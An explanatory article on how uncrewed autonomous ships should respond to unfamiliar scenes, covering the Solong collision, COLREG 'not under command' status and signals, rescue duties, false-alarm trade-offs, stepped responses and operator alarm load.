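On 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* struck the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* about 14 nautical miles off the Humber Estuary in England. One person died, according to *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* quotes interim findings that the *Solong* was travelling at about 16 knots in patchy visibility of 0.25 to 2 nautical miles, and that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. At that speed, a ship covers 0.25 nautical miles in 56 seconds and 2 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes. gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report* (2025) reports that the impact breached one of the tanker's cargo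 tanks and spilled aviation fuel into the sea and onto the *Solong*'s bow.

According to Riviera, an officer had taken over the tanker's anchor watch at around midnight, so it had been at anchor for more than nine hours when the *Solong* hit it at 09:47. An autonomous ship that stops and waits for an operator can't assume that other ships will notice it, so it should keep watching for approaching traffic and be ready to move.

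The collision is weak evidence of how likely this is. Both ships were crewed, one was at anchor in an area where ships wait to enter the estuary, and there was no anomaly alarm. MAIB's *Solong Stena Immaculate Interim Report* (2025) does not establish the cause, and lists watchkeeping, fatigue, the condition of the vessels, the environmental conditions and the use of the area as an anchorage among the matters still under investigation. To estimate the risk of stopping, researchers would need to know how many ships stop in similar places without being hit.

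A collision between US Navy test drone boats off California in July 2025, in which one boat reportedly stalled, would be a closer example of an unexpected stop. But it is weak evidence about a ship that stops on purpose, with working thrusters and its warning signals on. A stall is a breakdown, and the report does not show whether the other boat detected the stalled one or had time to avoid it.

### Whether an unsure ship is "not under command"

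Under COLREG Rule 18, a power-driven vessel underway must keep clear of a stopped ship that is "not under command", subject to the rules for narrow channels, traffic lanes and overtaking. A ship is not under command when an exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring as the rules require, so that it can't keep out of another vessel's way.

A ship whose engine or steering fails qualifies as not under command. Having no crew aboard is not enough, because that is how the ship normally operates, not an exceptional circumstance. IMO also wants every MASS to have a human master, which makes it hard to argue that a ship with no crew aboard is never under command.

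The dispute is about a ship whose engine and rudder work but whose perception system doesn't recognise the scene. One can argue for the status on the grounds that manoeuvring "as required" depends on information about which vessels are near and what they are doing, as well as on a working rudder. Without that information, the ship may turn into the path of the vessel it is supposed to avoid. Declaring the status would be honest, because it warns others not to rely on the ship to keep clear.

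However, a ship that meets an unfamiliar object can usually still avoid everything else. The cargo ship that can't identify a capsized yacht can still track the tanker behind it by radar and turn or slow down to avoid it. Strange scenes are also not very exceptional for a harbour ferry, whose designers have planned a response to them. If every strange scene let a ship claim priority, a ship with poor perception software would gain a right of way that a ship with better software lacked. That would be hard to reconcile with IMO's "no privilege" principle.

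Frequent use would also weaken the signal. An officer who often saw autonomous ships display it and then steam away normally might stop taking it seriously, even when a ship had really lost its steering.

A better test is whether the ship could at that moment keep out of the way of an approaching vessel. The table applies this test to five situations.

| Situation | Not under command? |
|---|---|
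| Cargo ship sees orange haze, and its radar works | No |
| Cargo ship stops for a strange object, with its engine ready | No |
| Ferry holds position at a safe distance from a diver flag | No |
| Ferry has stopped its thrusters because divers may be right beside it | Arguably yes |
| Cargo ship loses its cameras, its radar and the link to the operator | Yes |

In the fourth situation, the machinery works but the ferry can't use it without risking a death. That is an exceptional circumstance that prevents the ferry from keeping clear of other boats. The opposing view is that the ferry is choosing not to manoeuvre, since it could still move in an emergency. The first view seems better, because a rule meant to prevent accidents should not treat running over a diver as an available manoeuvre.

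The status should also end when the inability ends. If the operator confirms that the divers have moved away, the ferry should switch off the signals before it sets off.

The MASS Code's chapters on navigation and fallback states do not mention "not under command", so designers have to decide for themselves when the term applies and persuade the maritime authority. The record that lists each fallback state and its response would be a sensible place to specify the signals too, because otherwise the software might show the wrong lights even after entering the correct state.

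### Signalling a fallback

IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972) also sets out what a ship must display. For a power-driven ship 150 m long, the main signals are:

| What the ship is doing | Lights at night | Shape by day | Signal in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, under command | Masthead lights, sidelights, sternlight | None | One prolonged blast |
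| Stopped, under command | The same | None | Two prolonged blasts |
| Not under command, moving | Two red lights, one above the other, with sidelights and sternlight | Two balls, one above the other | One prolonged blast, then two short |
| Not under command, stopped | Two red lights, one above the other | Two balls, one above the other | One prolonged blast, then two short |
| At anchor | White light forward, lower white light aft, lit decks | One ball | Bell forward, then gong aft |

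In clear weather, a ship that has stopped under command looks the same as one making 12 knots, apart from its movement, and at night it shows the same lights. Anyone approaching has to work out from radar, AIS or a changing bearing that it has stopped, which is a good reason to announce the stop in other ways.

The two red lights make the ship's condition clearer but can make the ship harder to see. On a ship this size, masthead lights must be visible from at least six nautical miles, but the red lights need only be visible from three. A stopped vessel not under command also shows no sidelights, so others can't tell which way it is pointing. That is another reason to avoid this signal when the ship can manoeuvre.

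An uncrewed ship needs equipment to show and sound these signals. Lights are easy to switch on remotely, but somebody usually hoists the black balls by hand, so the ship needs a mechanism to raise them. It also needs microphones, since Rule 5 requires a lookout by hearing. Without them, it would miss the five short blasts that other ships sound when they doubt its intentions. IMO's earlier review of its conventions found that COLREG would need amending for the most autonomous ships, partly because of its rules on lights, shapes and sound signals.

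Between ships in sight of each other, one short blast on the whistle means "I am altering my course to starboard", two mean a turn to port, and three mean that the engine is running astern. There is no signal for slowing down or for having seen something unfamiliar. A ship may attract attention with other lights or sounds, provided nobody could mistake them for an existing signal. It may also point a searchlight towards a danger, which could be useful if the ship has located the strange object.

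The ship can give the remaining information by radio. IMO asks that an ROC be able to communicate reliably with third parties, including ports and vessel traffic services, and that operators be able to talk through the ship's own equipment. A good message would give the ship's name and position, what it is doing and what it will do next. The cargo ship might announce that it is slowing to 6 knots in the lane, will keep its course, and has an unidentified object ahead.

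The software should send this message itself, because an operator who needs three minutes to take over would send it too late. The message should contain only confirmed information. It should use "unidentified object", for example, because a mistaken "buoy ahead" could lead another ship to pass over the divers. The ship should also update its AIS status if it anchors or is not under command.

Not everyone will receive or understand these signals. A kayaker may have no radio, may not know what two black balls mean, and may assume it is safe to cross the bow of a stopped ferry. In a harbour, a plain spoken warning over a loudspeaker might work better than the formal signals.

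The ship must also recognise other vessels' signals. A boat that supports divers but is too small to show the full set of shapes must display a rigid copy of the diver flag, at least 1 m high. Such a boat counts as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, and a power-driven vessel must keep out of its way. If the software classifies the flag as decoration, it may wrongly treat the boat as the vessel that must give way. Based on the camera figures given earlier, software could pick out a flag this size at about 100 m. The flagged buoy in the harbour experiments does not have the same status as a diving boat, but ordinary seamanship would still require the ship to keep well clear of it.

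### When the unknown object is a person in distress

The collision rules set out how a ship should avoid a person in the water, but they don't oblige it to go back and help. That duty comes from SOLAS, and chapter 21 of the MASS Code extends it to autonomous ships. IMO asks the master to comply with the SOLAS requirements on helping people in distress. Friedman points out that the Code must also conform to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which contains its own duty to assist.

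The duty falls on the master, who can act only on what they know. Suppose the cargo ship passes a swimmer that its camera picked out at 25 m. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the picture, the ship will have travelled more than 1,100 m. If the ship then takes five minutes to turn and return, a swimmer drifting at 0.5 m per second may be 240 m from where it passed them. Whenever the alarm goes off, the ship should therefore automatically save the position and the camera pictures, and slow down. The operator would then know where to start searching and have less distance to cover.

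Some distress signals, such as red flares and orange smoke, are so rare that perception software may well not recognise them. The ship should therefore treat an unexplained alarm as possible distress until a person has looked at it. It doesn't have to turn back for every floating object, but it should not resume its voyage and close the alert just because it has passed the object.

Turning back in a traffic lane means heading against the traffic. Rule 2 could justify that in immediate danger, but the danger to other ships may outweigh the help one large cargo ship can give. The ship would often do better to slow down and leave the lane while the operator calls the coastguard and asks nearby vessels to help. A small crewed boat can lift someone from the water far more easily than an uncrewed ship with high sides.

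The ship may be the only one close enough to rescue people in distress. IMO therefore asks that its rescue equipment work safely with or without a crew, and that it be able to accommodate the people it picks up until they reach a place of safety. Those people should also have a way to talk to the remote operations centre (ROC), because someone pulled from cold water onto an empty ship will need to hear from a person quickly.

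While it recovers people, the ship may count as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, since COLREG includes vessels transferring persons while underway. That is arguable, because the definition refers to the nature of a vessel's work, and rescue is not a cargo ship's ordinary work. If the ship has stopped its propeller to protect people alongside, it has the same claim to be "not under command" as the ferry beside the divers. Either way, the operator should warn approaching ships by radio that people are in the water, because neither set of lights indicates this.

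## How false alarms change the best response

Every response has drawbacks, even when nothing is wrong. A needless stop delays the ferry's passengers, and in a traffic lane it leaves the cargo ship in the way of the vessels behind it. Whether a response is worth its drawbacks depends on how often the alarm is correct.

A false alarm here is an alarm for a scene, such as the inflatable flamingo, that needed no more than ordinary avoidance. Even a monitor that detected unfamiliar scenes perfectly would therefore give some false alarms.

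### One alarm in 57

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the ferry meets one scene that needs action in every 500 hours of sailing, and the monitor flags 90% of such scenes. It also gives one false alarm every 10 hours. Over 500 hours, the monitor gives on average 0.9 real alarms and 50 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 is real.

If the ferry stops for every alarm, let *B* be the average harm that a stop avoids in a real case, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping pays if

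0.9 × *B* > 50 × *C*

which means that *B* has to be more than about 56 times *C*.

The same ratio holds for a milder response, but *C* is then much smaller. Suppose a needless stop delays the ferry by four minutes, including the time for an operator to look and the ferry to set off again. Slowing from 5 knots to 3 for half a minute delays it by only 12 seconds, a twentieth as long. The table shows how much harm each response has to avoid in a real case, measured in needless stops.

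| | One false alarm per 10 hours | One false alarm per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 57 | 1 in 7 |
| Full stop pays above | 56 | 5.6 |
| Slight slowing pays above | 2.8 | 0.28 |

These figures show that slowing needs much less justification than stopping. But slowing also avoids less harm, so it is not necessarily the better response in every case.

The 56 needless stops for each real case add up to less than four hours of delay. Most people would accept that to save a diver's life, even if only some of the real cases would have ended in an accident. Delay is therefore a fairly weak argument against stopping, and the danger of the stop itself is a stronger one. If each needless stop in a traffic lane had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision, stopping would have to prevent an equally bad accident in at least one real case in 180 to offset that risk.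 Nobody has measured how often needless stops cause collisions or how often stopping in a real case prevents an accident.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stops the arm and restarts its task. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it gave false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of otherwise successful runs. Above that limit, the harm from needless restarts outweighed the benefit of catching failures. One simple monitor, set to give false alarms in about 5% of successful runs, did worse than having no monitor.

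A ship can probably tolerate more false alarms than that, because a failed run with the arm wasted only time. But the arm could also restart at any time for a fixed penalty, and a ship has no equivalent option.

The value of an alarm also depended on what the arm could do after one. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 included a moment when carrying on still had at least an even chance of success. When the arm could also use a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34, though in other tests the same script made success less likely.

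### Rates measured at sea

No one seems to have published a false-alarm rate for an anomaly monitor in service on a ship. The 4% from the small test by Christensen and colleagues is a share of images. At one image a second, it would mean 144 flagged images an hour. But consecutive images look alike, so the flags would come in clusters, and the test doesn't show how many separate alarms they would make.

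The most comparable false-alarm rates come from man-overboard detectors, which alert a ship's crew when someone falls into the sea. COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system* reports that one such system averaged 0.45 false alarms a day, where the international standard allows fewer than one. The maker of a second system, tested for 90 days on a cruise ship, claims a rate well below the limit, but Cruise Industry News' *Zelim's Man Overboard Detection System Becomes ISO-Certified* (2026) gives no number. Both claims come from the companies that sell the systems. These detectors look for only one kind of event, close to the ship, so a monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar in a harbour will probably give more false alarms.

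Even 0.45 false alarms a day is a lot compared with the number of real accidents. It comes to 164 a year on one ship. SlashGear's *What Technology Is Used In A Cruise Ship's Overboard Detection System?* cites an average of 19 passengers a year going overboard from cruise ships. If 300 ships had such a detector, together they would get about 2,600 false alarms for every passenger overboard.

The detector can still be worth having despite its false alarms, because the crew's first response is only to watch a video replay. In the MOBtronic trial, they ruled out each false alarm within seconds. Operators would not fit the system if every alarm made the ship turn round.

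### A response in steps

The ship should treat an unknown scene the same way, by immediately taking a minor action that it can easily undo. Another sensor or a person then checks the scene, and the ship responds more strongly if doubt remains or the distance shrinks.

The ferry's first step is to slow to 3 knots. If a kayak-sized object is 60 m ahead, the ferry has to start braking within about 13 seconds at 5 knots, but has almost 30 seconds at 3 knots. Slowing down therefore delays the ferry by 12 seconds but more than doubles the time for a second look.

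Suppose, again using invented figures, that the second look confirms 90% of real scenes and dismisses 90% of false alarms. In every 500 hours, 0.81 real alarms and five false ones remain, so about one in seven is real. A monitor with a tenth as many false alarms would achieve roughly the same proportion. Stopping for every false alarm would delay the ferry by 200 minutes. With the two steps, it loses about 10 minutes to slowing and 20 to needless stops.

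However, the second look wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real scenes that are flagged, or about one every 5,600 hours. It could dismiss far more if designers chose the wrong sensor, such as radar to look for a small flag.

Possible steps for the two ships might look like this:

| Step | Ferry | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Slow to 3 knots and save the camera pictures | Save the pictures, ready the engine and check the traffic behind; slow at once if the object is close or its distance is unknown |
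| Second look | Up to 20 seconds | Up to a minute, if the object is far off |
| If doubt remains or the distance shrinks | Stop and hold position, or drift if people may be in the water nearby | Slow to 6 knots, or turn within the route margin |
| If still unexplained | Wait for the operator, or go back along the track | Leave the lane |

Twenty seconds is too short for many operators to take a second look, so the ferry needs an automatic check to do it. If that check fails to explain the scene, the ferry stops and waits while the operator studies the picture. The cargo ship's first step may involve no change of course or speed, which avoids surprising another ship's crew if they expect it to hold both.

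Engineers have built something similar for known obstacles. *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* (Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a safety controller for an unmanned survey boat. The boat runs at full speed in normal operation, slows down near an obstacle and takes evasive action only on a collision course. In a fourth mode, the operator has control. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same four modes on an underwater vehicle. A controller for unrecognised scenes needs extra triggers for switching modes, because the perception system may be unable to determine where the obstacle is or whether there is one.

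### Separate thresholds for starting and ending

Suppose the monitor raises the alarm at a score of 0.24, and a buoy bobbing behind the waves makes the score swing between 0.23 and 0.25 every few seconds. With only one threshold, the ferry would slow down and speed up with each swing, and COLREG discourages such a series of small changes.

The remedy is to make the response harder to end than to start, which engineers call hysteresis. The ferry might slow when the score passes 0.24, but speed up only after the score has stayed below 0.20 for 30 seconds. It might also stop when an object comes within 25 m and not set off until the object is 40 m away. Another half-minute at 3 knots doubles the delay from each false alarm from 12 seconds to 24, which is still short.

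Foster and colleagues add hysteresis to the angle their controller uses to recognise a collision course, so that the boat doesn't abandon a manoeuvre too early. In the simplified version they formalise, however, the boat slows down and speeds up at the same distance from an obstacle, so a boat near that distance could still switch back and forth between the two.

The lower threshold can prevent needless switching, but after an unexplained alarm a person still has to decide that the scene is safe.

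### What false alarms do to the operator

In paragraph 13.3 of the MASS Code, IMO asks that alert systems be able to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. It also asks for an alert whenever a critical system leaves its ODD, which could mean one for every unknown scene. A stepped response makes it easier to meet both requests. The ship can first put a silent notice on the operator's screen, then sound an alarm if the second look fails to explain the scene. The operator may see the notice late, so this works only if the ship has already gained some time, for instance by slowing.

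Officers on crewed ships can lose track of alarms when there are too many. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports a survey of 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships and alarm counts from the bridges of two cruise ships. During one voyage of about 16 hours in calm weather, the bridge had 352 alarms, or 22 an hour. On a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, officers guessed that they had heard 50 to 70 alarms when there had been 163. The watchkeepers surveyed said that only 29% of their ten most typical alarms needed any action.

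An anomaly monitor that gave one false alarm every 10 hours would add less than half a percent to such a load. The greater risk is that the operator treats its alarm like the 220 others in that time. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* reports that overwhelmed crews silence alarms without acknowledging them, or bypass the circuits. If a monitor flags 90% of dangerous scenes but the operator dismisses half of those alarms, only 45% of the dangerous scenes are acted on. Remote operations centres may have fewer alarms than a cruise ship's bridge, but an operator with ten ships could receive engine and navigation alarms from all ten.

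Fixing the most frequent causes can help a good deal. On one cruise ship, a week's work with the engineers dealt with six of the ten most common engine-room alarms, which had made up about 21% of the total over six months. The ferry's operator could do the same by logging what sets off its monitor. If low sun at one quay causes a third of the false alarms, a lens hood may prevent them. Adding the pictures that cause false alarms to the monitor's store of ordinary scenes is riskier. If staff add a picture of a harmless flagged buoy, the monitor may not raise an alarm when it next detects a diver flag.

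### Two ships that need the same person

False alarms also take up the time of the person who has to answer the real ones. Suppose one operator supervises ten ferries with the alarm rates above and spends three minutes on each alarm. Together, the ferries produce about one alarm an hour. Each new alarm has about a 4.5% chance of arriving while the operator is still busy with another ferry, so this happens roughly once every 22 hours.

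Most of those clashes involve only false alarms. About once every 1,240 hours, or every 52 days if the ferries run around the clock, a real alarm comes while the operator is busy with another alarm. With ten times fewer false alarms, this would happen about once every 10,500 hours. These figures leave out the operator's other work, which would make clashes more common.

They also assume that alarms on different ferries are unrelated. But a low sun or a bank of smoke in one harbour could set off several monitors within a minute. IMO asks that anything abnormal affecting more than one ship count as an alarm, and that operators be able to judge which alert is most urgent. A sensible display would put first the ship with the least time before it must act. A ship that gets no answer should move to its next step automatically. The ferry can then hold position until the operator is free, but the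 cargo ship needs an answer sooner, so it is harder to supervise as one of ten ships.

### Whether a response in steps is too hard to approve

One objection to a stepped response is that it is far harder for an authority to test than a single stop. It has several thresholds and timers, which interact with collision avoidance and with the rules for a lost link. Four steps combined with four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link works, give 64 situations, and the order of events can matter as well. That makes it harder to meet IMO's request for a testable fallback response.

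One reply is that software can search all these combinations. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) reports such a search of an unmanned vessel's switching rules, which found three of the expected properties to be false. In one case, the vessel lost its link just when it had to give way to another vessel. It avoided the collision first, although the property required it to hold position. This was safer than holding position, so the search had exposed a mistaken expectation before anyone relied on it.

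Designers can also use the results directly in the case for approval. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) presents a method that turns written requirements into automatic checks and adds each result, including failures, to the structured safety argument. One of its checks covered more than 210,000 states of the software. If designers change a threshold, they can rerun the checks and replace the old evidence.

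Designers also don't have to treat every step as a fallback state. A ferry that slows to 3 knots while a camera check runs may still be within its operational envelope, in a degraded state. Only the stronger steps, such as holding position, would then need approval as fallback responses. Stopping at every alarm would put the ferry in a fallback state hundreds of times a year, but DNV advises that frequent events should not force a ship into one.

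These methods check whether the software switches as intended, but an authority needs to know more than that. The model used by Foster and colleagues has no wind and only stationary obstacles, and it does not specify the evasive manoeuvre. The threshold of 0.24 and the rate of one false alarm every 10 hours have to be justified by trials and service records, because no proof can show that they are right. If false alarms turn out to come once an hour, about one alarm in 560 is genuine, and the company should repeat the part of its risk assessment that relied on the old rate.
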